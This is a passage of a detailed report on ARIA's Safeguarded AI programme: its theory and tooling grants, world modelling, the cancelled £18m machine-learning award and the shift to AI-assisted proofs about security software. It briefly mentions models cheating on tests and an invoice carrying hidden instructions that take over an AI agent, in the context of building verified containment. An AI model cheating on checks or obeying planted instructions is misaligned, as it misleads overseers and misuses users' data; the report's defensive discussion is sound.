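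According to the introduction to Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the introduction and more or less the entire project. If so, researchers with an idea about logic can now get a working prototype without a team of programmers. However, ARIA asked for much more than a prototype. Notes stored with Obsidian Systems' copy describe geolog as a tool for research and teaching that is unsuitable for production, with only toy examples of Petri nets and no database transactions. The copy dates from February 2026, so later versions may be better.

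### The decisions due after a year

ARIA planned for the tooling projects to begin in early June 2025, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months, around June 2026. Interface teams had to show that they could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces, and backend teams had to show that they had worked out the requirements. Neither group needed a finished product, so the rough state of geolog in February 2026 doesn't mean that anyone failed.

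ARIA's programme page doesn't list any results. HASH probably passed, because ARIA interviewed its leaders on 25 June 2026 about their plans for UHURA over the following year, though nobody in the interview mentions a decision. There is no similar evidence that Ink & Switch or Obsidian passed.

A backend team that passed has 15 months left to build the software. The timing is awkward because Myers and his colleagues were due to finish defining the whole theory in September 2026, about three months after the backend teams had to show that they knew what to implement.

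## World modelling and the machine-learning team

The theory teams' language and the tooling teams' software come without models, so somebody has to write them. People in the programme call this work "world modelling", but they use the phrase for three jobs that need different people. Mathematicians design the formalisms that others use to write models. Domain modellers build a model of one real system with the people who run it. Machine-learning researchers train AI to help write such models. ARIA planned to give one institution £18m for this third job and three related tasks.

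### Designing the formalisms

Fernando Rosas, at the University of Sussex, leads a theory project on *computational mechanics*. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this approach in 1989 to find the smallest description of a process that still predicts it as well as possible. It groups together histories that give the same odds for everything that could come next, and each group is a *causal state*.

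Suppose a log records, minute by minute, whether a pump was on or off. An idle pump starts with probability 0.5 each minute. Once it starts, it runs for exactly two minutes and may then start again at once. A modeller who looks only at the last entry will find that "on" follows "on" 75 per cent of the time. That figure is an average of two cases. Halfway through a run, the pump is certain to be on in the next minute, and at the end of a run the chance is 50 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the modeller has to count the "on" entries since the last "off". An odd number means the pump is halfway through a run. So once the log contains an "off", its possible histories fall into two causal states, depending on whether that count is odd or even.

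The title of Rosas's project in ARIA's list of Creators refers to "multi-scale compositional abstractions". A hundred of these pumps have 2^100 combinations of causal states, but an engineer who cares about the total flow needs only the number of pumps that are halfway through a run, which has 101 possible values. If 30 are halfway, those 30 will run for another minute and each of the other 70 will start with probability 0.5. The pumps that start make up the next minute's halfway count, so knowing which pump is which would not improve the engineer's predictions of the total flow. The total volume in the two-tank example was a worse summary because it left out which tank the water was in.

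Despite its name, a causal state only predicts what a process will do if left alone. A controller intervenes in the process, so a world model needs the theory extended to processes that receive inputs.

Alex Kavvos, at the University of Bristol, leads a project called Event Structures as World Models. Mogens Nielsen, Gordon Plotkin and Glynn Winskel developed event structures around 1980 to describe computations in which several things happen at once. An event structure is a set of events, together with a record of which events must happen before others and which exclude each other. An event can happen once all the events it depends on have happened, provided no event that excludes it has happened.

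```
main bursts --> alarm --+--> backup pump starts
                        |
                        +--> crew isolates pipe --+--> crew repairs pipe

|      (one or the other)

+--> crew replaces pipe
```

No arrow connects the backup pump with the crew, so either can come first. A model that lists every state of the system would have to include both orders, and such lists grow quickly. Ten independent repairs are ten events in an event structure, but they produce 1,024 possible situations and can happen in 3,628,800 orders. A proof about the ten events can cover all those orders at once. But basic event structures don't include water levels, durations or probabilities, all of which a world model of a water network would need.

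ARIA listed both projects as active in August 2026. Rosas's subject requires information theory and statistics, Kavvos's requires the theory of concurrent programs, and neither requires knowledge of pumps. Success in this work means proving a theorem about what a formalism can express or leave out.

### Modelling a real supply chain

In its applications call of August 2024, ARIA asked teams to write models and specifications for particular industries by hand, or find existing ones, because the AI tools for writing them would arrive only in a later phase. It wanted each team to produce a "curriculum" of test problems from its industry, starting with simple ones, and planned to use these as benchmarks for the entire programme. It judged progress partly by whether a team could get the necessary data and understood what customers needed.

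HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry for SAILS, its project on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team also built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified where guaranteed-safe AI looked most useful.

An invented example shows what interviews contribute. On paper, a factory takes 10 days to make a batch of vaccine, 5 to test it and 3 to ship it. From these times, a machine could prove that a hospital ordering 25 days before it runs out will always receive its vaccine in time. Then a laboratory manager mentions that about one batch in 20 needs a second test, which takes a fortnight. Those batches arrive after 32 days, a week too late. She might add that most second tests happen in August, when half the laboratory is on holiday, so several hospitals could run out together. Checking the proof would not have revealed these problems,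 because it was correct for the times on paper.

The curriculum for this example might begin with one factory and one hospital, continue with several factories that share a laboratory, and end with a national network whose demand nobody can predict exactly. Deciding what to leave out at each stage takes experience of simulation and statistics, and patience with interviewees. Vilkinsons says HASH's experience comes from agent-based simulation, in which many simulated people or firms each follow their own rules, and from earlier work with the University of Oxford.

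ARIA now funds less of this expertise than it had planned. It dropped the second phase of these applications, for which it had set aside a little over £8m, but it let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. In May 2026, HASH was still looking for industrial partners in other supply chains.

### Four objectives for one laboratory

ARIA's machine-learning area was supposed to automate much of this modelling and most of the steps that follow it. Under the plan ARIA described in April 2025, the winning institution would copy a frontier model that somebody else had trained and train the copies further for different jobs. Some copies, with roughly human ability or less, would help people write world models and specifications. A much more capable system, too dangerous to deploy directly, would stay in a secure environment and produce controllers and proof certificates. ARIA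 set four objectives and warned applicants against tackling them separately or one after another, because each relied on the others.

The *world-modelling* objective was to train the assistants. ARIA wanted the models built with them to be auditable by people, consistent with current science and able to predict the effect of any relevant intervention. Learning patterns from records does not guarantee that a system can predict such effects. In a town's logs, the pump is usually on when the tank is low, because that is when operators switch it on. A system that had learned only this pattern might conclude that switching the pump off would raise the water level. With the kind of assistant ARIA wanted, an engineer would write down that pumping adds 3 centimetres a minute, compare the model's predictions with the logs and revise the model where they differ. Training such an assistant requires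 knowledge of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. It also requires skill in teaching language models to write in a new formal language from few examples.

The *coherent reasoning* objective was about calculating with the model once it exists. If a water network has 40 valves that may each be stuck, an exact calculation of the flood risk may have to go through 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million combinations a second, that takes about 13 days, and with 60 valves it takes about 36,500 years.

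ARIA suggested two ways around this. One is *amortised inference*, in which researchers train a neural network on many cases drawn from the world model until it can estimate the answer to a new question almost immediately. If the network estimates badly, the risk estimate will be wrong. The other keeps an exact search algorithm and uses a neural network only to guess which possibilities to try first, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the answer wrong.

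ARIA thought both would be more consistent than a system trained end to end with no constraints on its answers. Such a system might estimate the risk of a flood at 3 per cent, of a flood with frost at 2 per cent and of a flood without frost at 2 per cent, although the last two must add up to the first. Specialists in approximate probabilistic inference and people who design search algorithms work on this sort of problem.

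*Safety verification* aimed to bound the risk of a particular action or plan, so that the system could reject any whose bound was too high. The certificates ARIA preferred could come from a proof search that uses *in-context learning*, in which a language model improves at a task from material in its prompt, without further training. For the pump, the AI might propose a rule, learn from the checker that the rule fails at 4.99 metres with the pump on, and use that counterexample in its next attempt. The tooling teams were to build the software that returns such messages. ARIA also allowed amortised inference, although it gives weaker evidence than a certificate. The work needs people who understand both automated theorem proving and the training of language models.

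The last objective, *policy training*, would produce the controller itself. ARIA's earlier *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* includes "RL", for reinforcement learning, in the objective's name. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it can produce a controller that makes small daily gains but risks a rare disaster. ARIA wanted the controller to have a safety guarantee over a finite period. The length of that period matters a great deal, because a guarantee that the risk is at most 0.1 per cent each day still allows a risk of up to 36.5 per cent over a year.

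The researchers also had to train a backup controller, which limits what the main one may do. Suppose the backup for the water tank needs five minutes to start the pump, and the level can fall by 2 centimetres a minute until then, or 10 centimetres in total. The main controller must hand over at 1.10 metres or higher to protect the 1-metre limit, even if letting the tank run lower would save electricity. To work out such margins for a power grid, a researcher has to know both control theory and reinforcement learning.

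### Why ARIA wanted a single non-profit

By August 2024, ARIA planned to make a single award. The plan appears in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a revision of the original thesis, and ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) specifies a non-profit. ARIA wanted a single recipient partly because the four objectives depended on one another and partly for security. An AI that can search a model of the power grid for every way it might fail, in order to rule those failures out, can also find ways to attack the grid. ARIA wanted all the technical work done in one secure environment, with protection for the trained models and the ideas behind the algorithms. It expected the institution to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets.

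ARIA refused to fund companies or universities directly, because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about releasing the technology served humanity. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what universities might create.

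In its June 2025 call for the £18m award, ARIA allowed applicants up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for organisational ones. It asked how they would make the institution's non-profit status as hard as possible to change, prevent a later restructuring from taking away its inventions, and pay for enough computing power without weakening the board's independence. Applicants also needed at least £3.6m in conditional commitments from other funders, and ARIA encouraged them to attach letters from researchers who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded.

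This emphasis makes sense if the technology is as dangerous as ARIA thought it might be. A board that decides whether to release a dangerous system should exist before the system does, and a profit motive is hard to remove once investors have bought shares. But it was a lot to ask of a project that would run for only two years, 2026 and 2027. A new institution would have spent part of that time hiring staff and securing its premises, while ordinary frontier models kept improving.

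ARIA anticipated this problem. It asked applicants to propose a measure of progress for each objective, test existing AI tools on it, and predict how the scores would change over two years, given both their own work and the general improvement in AI. Applicants who answered honestly might therefore have had to show that most of the expected progress would happen without the £18m.

The institution was also due to approve the tooling teams' initial requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in autumn 2027. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, the toolkit lost its planned maintainer.

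### The first grants and the cancellation

ARIA set aside £1m for the preliminary phase, or £200,000 each if five teams shared it equally. Each grant was meant to pay for one or two full-time staff and could also cover the legal and accountancy costs of founding an institution. Teams could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. People who missed the April deadline could apply until mid-August for a meeting without a grant. Anyone could compete for the £18m.

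By June 2025, ARIA had funded what it called "a handful of teams". Its archive of past calls repeats the maximum of five but does not name the teams or describe their proposals. The 14 questions that every full proposal had to answer are public, but ARIA's account does not show how the teams answered them, whether they favoured, for example, amortised inference or proof search, or how many were existing organisations.

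Applications for the £18m closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA, which had warned in April that it might fund nobody, never made the award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked whether they should stop the process. Dalrymple hadn't thought that was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision in a call.

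His reason was that a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He did not mention the quality of the applicants. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations, so he was responding to a trend across four or five models.

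He also had a theory of how the programme's tools might speed this up. AI companies need hard new tasks for training, and a proof checker can supply them. A model that writes code to pass a list of tests can learn to cheat on them, but cheating is much harder when a checker requires a proof covering every case. If companies trained their models on ARIA's open-source tools, the models would get better at using those tools, at no cost to ARIA.

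The case for a secure laboratory also weakened. When ARIA later explained why it was moving its applications towards cybersecurity, it said events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Keeping one laboratory's model secret protects much less if anyone can obtain a comparable one elsewhere.

### What has happened to the forecast

Dalrymple didn't say which capabilities he meant or how soon "soon" was, so nobody can mark his forecast simply right or wrong. The trend he relied on did continue. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the most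 that METR's tasks can reliably measure. A correction in March had lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth, but the rise is far larger. Ammann's thesis gives another example from a test called MirrorCode, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that might have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks.

These tests cover software, so they provide little evidence about proofs. Two AI systems that write their proofs in Lean provide more direct evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest.

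Two companies had built systems that find hard proofs and write them in a form that a small program can check, which gives Dalrymple some support on safety verification. But both results came before his forecast, so they show that the ability was already developing, not that it has since been achieved. Olympiad problems also have short statements and known solutions, and the problem of certifying that a power grid is safe may not have either.

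ARIA is funding its eight cybersecurity projects to answer the related question of whether AI can help with proofs about production software and hardware. It probably wouldn't need so many experiments if it thought existing models could already do this reliably.

The other three objectives have less evidence behind them. The Olympiad results are weak evidence about coherent reasoning, because proving theorems differs from keeping thousands of probability estimates consistent. They also don't involve training a controller for a power grid with a backup that can always take over. A good coding model could write and run much of the training software, but someone would still have to build the world model in which the controller learns.

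People close to the programme have made different choices about world-modelling. Vilkinsons says that Ammann stepped back in her thesis from training AI for this purpose, and that HASH is continuing to invest in it because the question still matters. HASH sells software for building world models, so it has a commercial reason to think so, but it has also spent longer than most talking to the people whose knowledge the models need. Ammann kept part of the objective, and wants the interface teams to develop ways for people and AI to write world models together, using whatever general models are available.

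### From theorems to physical systems

Whether a talented prover is also a talented modeller depends on the part of the modelling. Some parts are already mathematics. Once engineers have fixed the equations for a power grid and the limit on its risk, finding a certificate is a search for a proof. The program that had difficulty proving a lower bound on the gambler's risk of ruin searched only among polynomials. An AI with a wide knowledge of mathematics would probably recognise the problem and try powers, which solve it exactly. A power grid would be a harder problem of the same kind, because no textbook gives the formula.

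Writing down the equations may also transfer reasonably well. ARIA restricted its applications to systems that scientists already understand in principle, so the physics is in textbooks, and frontier models have learned from many textbooks. Turning an engineering manual into a formal model is similar to turning the informal steps of a proof into Lean, which is part of how Aristotle works.

World modelling becomes difficult when it depends on unwritten local facts, such as the August delays in the laboratory. Skill at proofs doesn't help with these, and the way AI companies train that skill doesn't extend easily to world modelling. Lean can reliably check a million attempted proofs overnight. To check a million proposed models of a vaccine supply chain, someone would have to compare them with the real one, which might have only a few serious shortages a year. A simulator could produce shortages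 faster, but it is itself a model that somebody has to check.

So the forecast looks strongest for searching for certificates, plausible for drafting equations, and weakest for learning how a particular system works from the people who run it. ARIA's decision may still have been sensible, because the £18m was for training AI, and more training probably wouldn't have replaced the 80 interviews. The institution might have made a better assistant for interviewers, but a general model with a well-designed interface could also do much of that job.

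A fairly cheap experiment would help settle the matter. The applications teams were supposed to write models by hand and arrange them from simple to complex, partly so the programme could use them as benchmarks. Researchers could give a frontier model the same documents and interview transcripts, ask it to write its own models, and have people from the industry look for mistakes in both sets without knowing which was which. They could then repeat the exercise without the transcripts to see how much the interviews contributed. ARIA's programme page reports no such comparison.

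ARIA has moved most of its applications money to verified software, where the question matters less. Verifying software usually doesn't require a separate model of something like a river or a laboratory, because the rules of the programming language already determine what the code will do. ARIA made this point in its 2024 applications call, describing the world model as implicit in the logic of the specification. But it excluded verified software from that call, saying that AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and asked firms that specialised in it to get in touch about physical systems instead.

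## Proof engineers for security-critical software

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20m for the software verification it had excluded two years earlier. It was now looking for *proof engineers*, who build and maintain large machine-checked proofs about real software or hardware.

The theory Creators' proofs are about a language, so they rarely need to change once finished. A proof engineer works on one program. It has thousands of details, and its developers keep changing it.

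Suppose a town puts a gateway between its water pump and the internet. The gateway keeps a list of the devices that may control the pump. It can add a device, remove one, or pass on a command. A proof engineer has to prove that the gateway would accept commands only from devices on the list. She shows that this is true at the start and that none of the three operations can make it false. A real component might have 30 operations and 40 such rules, which would require 1,200 small proofs, and each new rule would add 30 more.

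Then a developer speeds up the gateway by having it store each device's approval for one minute. The proof for "remove" now fails, because the gateway could go on accepting commands from a removed device until the minute is up. The engineer can make the gateway delete a device's stored approval as soon as the device is removed, and repair the proof. Or she can weaken the rule to "a removed device loses access within a minute", which may be easier to prove. Whether a minute is short enough depends on what someone with a stolen laptop could do to the pump in that time. A proof assistant can't be used to decide that, so the work requires security judgement as well as skill with proofs.

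### seL4 and HACMS

The best-known piece of proof engineering is the verification of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices). Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to Ammann's cybersecurity call. At that rate, about 340 lines per person per year, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years, and larger systems have usually needed more effort per line. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

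DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether such proofs hold up under attack. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that its teams built formally verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017, including for a manned helicopter, and that expert red teams could not break it. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, but it tests whether the engineers proved the right property, which the proof can't do. ARIA cites a paper on HACMS whose lead author, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

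HACMS ended nine years ago, and formal methods still haven't become standard in industry. Ammann blames the time and specialised expertise they require, and she expects AI to reduce both. Her main evidence is a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in which ordinary language models had to write code that provably met each of more than 12,000 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof search to an automatic solver. They managed 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Newer models probably do better. However, the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Ammann accepts that getting them right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

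Her other example shows why. The team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. This is a strong result, but it covers only files that the library itself compressed. A program connected to the internet also receives files from strangers, who may send data that no correct compressor would produce. Somebody with a background in security would notice this gap and ask for a second theorem to cover such data.

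### What the teams had to combine

ARIA wanted teams, typically of two to four people, that could cover security and systems engineering, formal methods, and AI-assisted work. For the gateway, the security engineer would decide which attackers to plan for and whether a minute's delay is acceptable. The proof engineer would turn those decisions into a precise claim and organise the proof. The person running the AI would have it write most of the code and the 1,200 small proofs, and make sure it didn't change the claim to make the work easier.

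A proposal could be no longer than five pages. It had to state the component, the threat model (what the attacker can do), the exact properties to prove, and everything the proof would take for granted. ARIA judged proposals on six criteria:

- the value of the target;
- how precisely the team had defined it;
- whether AI made possible something that people could not do alone;
- responsibility, including honesty about the limits of the claim;
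- the team's motivation and strength;
- the benefit to the UK.

The programme said it was investing mainly in the quality and ambition of the team, because the targets would change during the project. It turned down prototypes with no realistic route to use and tooling projects that did not deliver a security component.

ARIA gave six examples of suitable targets. Each proof would cover only part of what users might assume it covers.

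| Component | What the team would prove | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for private networks that use WireGuard, an encryption protocol | Only authorised devices can find and reach the machines that the policy allows | The encrypted connection itself and the issuing of identities |
| SSH server, for logging in to remote machines | It processes each input according to the standard or rejects it, and opens a session only after a valid login | The cryptography and the operating system |
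| TLS 1.3 server, for encrypted web traffic | The same, and the two sides use the strongest settings they share | The basic cryptography, the operating system and the hardware |
| Output filter for an AI model | Every output goes through every check, in order | Whether the checks judge correctly |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | The AI and other software that write the proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files for which it holds a token | Whether the agent uses them well |

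Applicants also had to say at which level their claim would hold. Engineers usually write and verify source code, but a compiler translates it into machine code and may introduce a mistake. Below that is the processor, whose manual may describe its behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that are noticed only when two manufacturers read them differently. ARIA wanted proofs to cover lower levels, since an attacker can still work at any level below the verified one. Proving anything about a processor requires a precise definition of what its instructions mean. Proof engineers therefore depend on the kind of semantics that the theory area funded, though for chips and programming languages instead of water and electricity.

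Even complete success would stop only some attacks, because a proof about code doesn't prevent other methods, such as deceiving staff or tampering with suppliers. ARIA limited its claim to attacks that exploit the behaviour of code, and it cites an estimate that these account for 30–40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

### Six weeks to build, one to attack

The projects run in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team then attacks it for a week and reports what it tried and what worked. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

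Four people working for six weeks put in a little under half a person-year, enough to verify about 160 lines at seL4's rate. To finish a project as large as seL4 in one sprint, they would have to work nearly 60 times as fast. ARIA doesn't ask for that, and prefers a series of targets in which the early ones are useful by themselves and prepare the team for harder ones. Over the full 15 months, the same four people could verify something of seL4's size by working five or six times as fast, which seems much more reasonable to expect from AI.

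Because of this dependence on AI, ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Seven sprints at that rate would cost £1.4m, about half of a typical award.

The red team works separately from the blue teams, and ARIA won't appoint one organisation to do both jobs. The red team can read a blue team's work throughout the build, so it doesn't have to spend its week learning how the system works. It looks for what the proof missed, such as an incomplete specification, an attacker nobody planned for, or an assumption that fails in practice. ARIA ruled out penetration-testing firms (companies that clients pay to attack their systems) with no real engagement with formal methods, since testers who can't read a specification have no good way of telling what it leaves out.

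Blue teams can keep the rights to their software, but they must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. If a team takes no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

### Finding the missing teammate

Few people have verified a large program, defended a real network and built a reliable system of AI agents. ARIA runs an optional online teaming platform for applicants who need collaborators. They can enter their field, the expertise they are looking for and their contact details, and then approach others listed there.

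ARIA's description of a strong team applies to the group as a whole, so a proof engineer who has never run a server can take part. A team made up only of such engineers would have trouble applying, because proposals that don't make AI central are unlikely to win and ARIA rejects those with a weak defensive purpose. A security company with no proof expertise would fail because it couldn't offer a formal guarantee. The teams are so small that some people must cover more than one field, and in a team of two, at least one person must cover two of the three fields.

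The platform shows that ARIA expected good applicants to lack some of the skills. It is weak evidence of how scarce those skills are, because someone who doesn't know the field would have trouble finding people with even common skills.

### The eight projects

ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. By mid-October 2026, its programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects, and by 2 December ARIA had put their combined funding at £22m, slightly more than the call had advertised. If all eight are blue teams, they receive an average of £2.75m each. If one is the red team and receives the advertised £2m–£3m, the other seven receive an average of £2.7m–£2.9m each. Both averages fit the advertised range for blue teams, and in both cases ARIA chose more blue teams than it had planned. The extra teams could strain the red team, which expected to work with three to five blue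 teams at a time and has only one week per sprint for its attacks.

According to the programme page, the projects' purposes include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In its announcement, "Can AI help us prove software is secure?", ARIA also mentions proofs about production hardware, which was not among the six example targets.

Containing an agent probably means something like the runtime in the table. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to one folder of invoices, and an invoice contains hidden instructions that take over the agent. The agent might then misuse the invoices, but if the runtime is correct, the agent can't open the company's email, because it has no token for the email and can't forge one. The proof engineer has to show that no way of passing tokens on, including to other agents, creates new access. seL4 already controls access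 with such tokens, so a team could build on its proofs and would mainly have to add the part that deals with agents' tools and files.

Android is more of a maintenance problem because phones receive regular updates. Any update might break a proof, as the gateway's one-minute memory did. Verifying one version will do little for users unless the team, or an AI, can repair the proofs about as fast as developers change the code.

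ARIA's programme page doesn't name the projects' leads, institutions or proof tools, or describe the mix of skills in each team, so it is unclear from the page whether any theory or tooling Creators have won a second award. Most of them would have had to change direction, because the earlier work that ARIA cites in its examples, such as seL4 and the verified cryptographic library HACL*, comes from a different research community from the 22 theory projects. Among the theory leads, Komendantskaya and Atkey are fairly close to that community because they treat verification as a problem for programming-language research. Yoshida, whose closed project was about making components follow their communication protocols, is also fairly close.

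The programme may also have lost its director soon after the projects began. ARIA's team list named Ammann as Programme Director in mid-October but did not include her on 2 December, so she has probably left the post. Her departure would matter more here than for ordinary grants, because the blue teams have to agree a new target with ARIA every eight weeks.

### The rolling call

The rolling call that opened in September 2026 offers blue teams the same £2.5m–£3.5m each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. More than half of the costs and staff time should normally be in the UK. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page still describes a £20m call for three to six blue teams, but the first eight projects take £22m. It's unclear how much money remains for new ones.

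ARIA was due to notify the first rolling applicants on 30 November. Two days later, its programme page still showed eight projects and no new award. Some applicants may have succeeded, since ARIA allowed up to four weeks between notification and contract in the first round, but it had also warned that it might fund nobody in a given cycle. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for at most five sprints before the programme ends in November.

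## Who applied, how they were judged and who was funded

ARIA can judge a cybersecurity team every eight weeks by what it has built and whether the red team broke it. The theory teams had nothing a red team could attack, so in 2024 ARIA had to choose them by the problems they proposed to solve. It later asked them to judge one another.

### One proposal in seven weeks

ARIA's standard process begins with a short concept paper, but ARIA told an applicant that it had dropped this stage from the theory call and allowed more time for the full proposal instead. Applicants had just under seven weeks to submit, from 11 April to 28 May 2024. ARIA scheduled its review for 24 June and its decisions for 10 July. Between those dates, shortlisted applicants met the Programme Director, who raised any remaining doubts.

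In the theory call, ARIA asked each applicant for a problem that was "plausibly critical", meaning that the best plan for the theory area might well require solving it. For example, an applicant could propose to find out when safety proofs for two connected systems combine into one proof, and argue that no plan for a power grid would work without this. Applicants didn't have to solve the whole problem or know the rest of the plan, and ARIA didn't claim to have a full plan.

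She also had to explain how the project differed from what she would have done without ARIA's money. ARIA advised applicants to give equal space to criteria, ideas and alternatives. Good criteria showed that a team could ask the right questions, one or two new ideas showed that it could contribute, and a discussion of the alternatives showed that it could criticise its own thinking. Ideally, an applicant would take three versions of a new idea that look equally good, show that one is worse, and leave the choice between the other two open. An applicant working on uncertainty, for example, could reject the model that records every coin toss, then leave open whether convex sets or named unknowns suit more world models.

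### Uneven proposals welcome

ARIA assessed theory proposals on what they added to the programme, how they differed from work funded elsewhere, how clearly they defined the research, how they handled ethical and legal risks, and how much the applicants knew and cared about the problem. It expected proposals to be strong on some of these and weak on others. Reviewers from inside and outside ARIA gave independent opinions, but the Programme Director recommended the winners and had to justify the choice internally. ARIA made its final selection with the whole portfolio in mind, so it could turn down a good proposal in favour of a similar one.

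Foreign applicants had to pass an additional test, in which ARIA weighed the benefit to the UK against the next best proposal from a British applicant. People who planned to move to the UK and do most of the work there counted as British.

The call set no maximum for a single proposal and allowed several from the same institution. Teams could include the cost of postdoctoral researchers they hadn't yet hired. ARIA was also open to early-career project leads, and to buying more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time. Its original list of theory Creators gives university job titles for only three people and nobody's share of time, so it doesn't show how often ARIA did either. The call also invited proposals to produce teaching material, but none of the 22 projects the list describes is mainly about that.

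ARIA was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probability or cause and effect. It also discouraged joint bids from several institutions, or from groups that wouldn't work together about once a week. It can't have been strict about institutions, because five of the winning projects name people from more than one organisation. Silva's team, for example, was split between London and Cornell University in the United States.

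### Creators as judges

After the awards, the theory teams met every quarter and had to discuss how to make their abstractions compatible. ARIA planned to give all the programme's Creators a confidential survey about one another twice a year. It wanted to know whether each team used the others' results, whether the others used its results, how well it collaborated, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited by its work.

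ARIA said these measures were meant to approximate each team's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. A team's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose team A designs a language worth 2 points by itself, and team B proves theorems about that language, which are worth nothing without it. Together, their work is worth 10 points.

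| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 8 |
| B, then A | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

B gets 4 points even though its work is worthless alone. With 22 teams, nobody could work out the value of every combination, so ARIA relied on colleagues' opinions instead.

This makes sense for a programme that aims for one common language, since even an excellent theorem adds little to that language if no other team can use it. But it puts pressure on anyone whose mathematics takes colleagues a long time to understand. DOTS became the centre of the theory, but Corfield was still asking for help with its central definition in September 2025, when the first year's funding was about to end. The survey's answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they influenced which projects continued.

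### The missing number of applicants

ARIA's calls and programme pages don't give the number of applicants in any area. In the tender notice for the theory work, ARIA said it expected to fund several applicants, but it published the notice on the day the call opened, before it had received any bids.

Nobody outside ARIA can calculate a success rate without knowing how many teams applied for theory funding. If 30 applied, ARIA's 22 awards went to 73 per cent of them, and it may have funded nearly everyone with a relevant idea. If 300 applied, it funded 7 per cent and rejected a large number of teams. ARIA made six more awards than its planned maximum, so it evidently found at least 22 proposals worth funding, but that could be true in either case.

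The other calls at least show what kinds of applicant ARIA wanted. In its applications call, ARIA (2024) sought product developers and organisations that would use the products, from individuals to large companies, in safety-critical industries where AI was too unreliable to deploy at scale. In its sociotechnical call, ARIA (2024) wanted teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. For the first phase of the machine-learning area, ARIA (2025) invited new founding teams, as well as existing organisations that wanted to create an affiliated non-profit.

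When ARIA accepted late proposals for the machine-learning call that summer, it cut the maximum length from four pages to three and said it wanted to make the £18m award accessible to strong teams. ARIA probably wanted more competition than it had, but it might have done the same with a dozen good candidates, so this is only weak evidence of how many teams had applied.

### Planned and actual awards

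The table compares how many teams ARIA planned to fund with how many it funded. The planned number of tooling teams comes from the joint call by ARIA (2025), and the figures for the second machine-learning phase and the cybersecurity call are from earlier sections.

| Area | Planned budget | Planned awards | Actual awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | £3.5m | 10–16 | 22 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | 10 | 9 |
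| Sociotechnical integration, first phase | £3.4m | 2–6 | 6 |
| Tooling | £14.2m | 3–6 | Unconfirmed; 2 identified and 1 likely |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1m | Up to 5 | "A handful" |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18m | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | 3–6 blue teams and 1 red team | 8 projects, for £22m |

With Obsidian Systems, the likely third team, the tooling count would reach the bottom of the planned range.

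If ARIA kept to its £3.5m, the average theory award was at most about £159,000. With the planned 10 to 16 awards, the average would have been between £219,000 and £350,000, so ARIA seems to have chosen to fund more projects rather than larger ones. Its original list names 58 people, four of whom appear on two projects each. Split among them, £3.5m would be about £60,000 per person for the year, before any other costs, so many were probably working on their projects part-time. The awards can't have been equal, since Staton's team had nine people and Corfield worked alone.

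The budgets are hard to reconcile with the programme's £59m. Without the cancelled £18m award, they total £51.4m, including £1.9m that ARIA had planned for a second theory phase and using the £22m figure for cybersecurity. That leaves only £7.6m, but Ammann writes that ARIA moved the whole £18m from machine learning to tooling. This is possible only if other areas cost much less than planned, the total grew, or some of the £18m later went to cybersecurity. ARIA doesn't explain which on its programme pages.

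### The six sociotechnical teams

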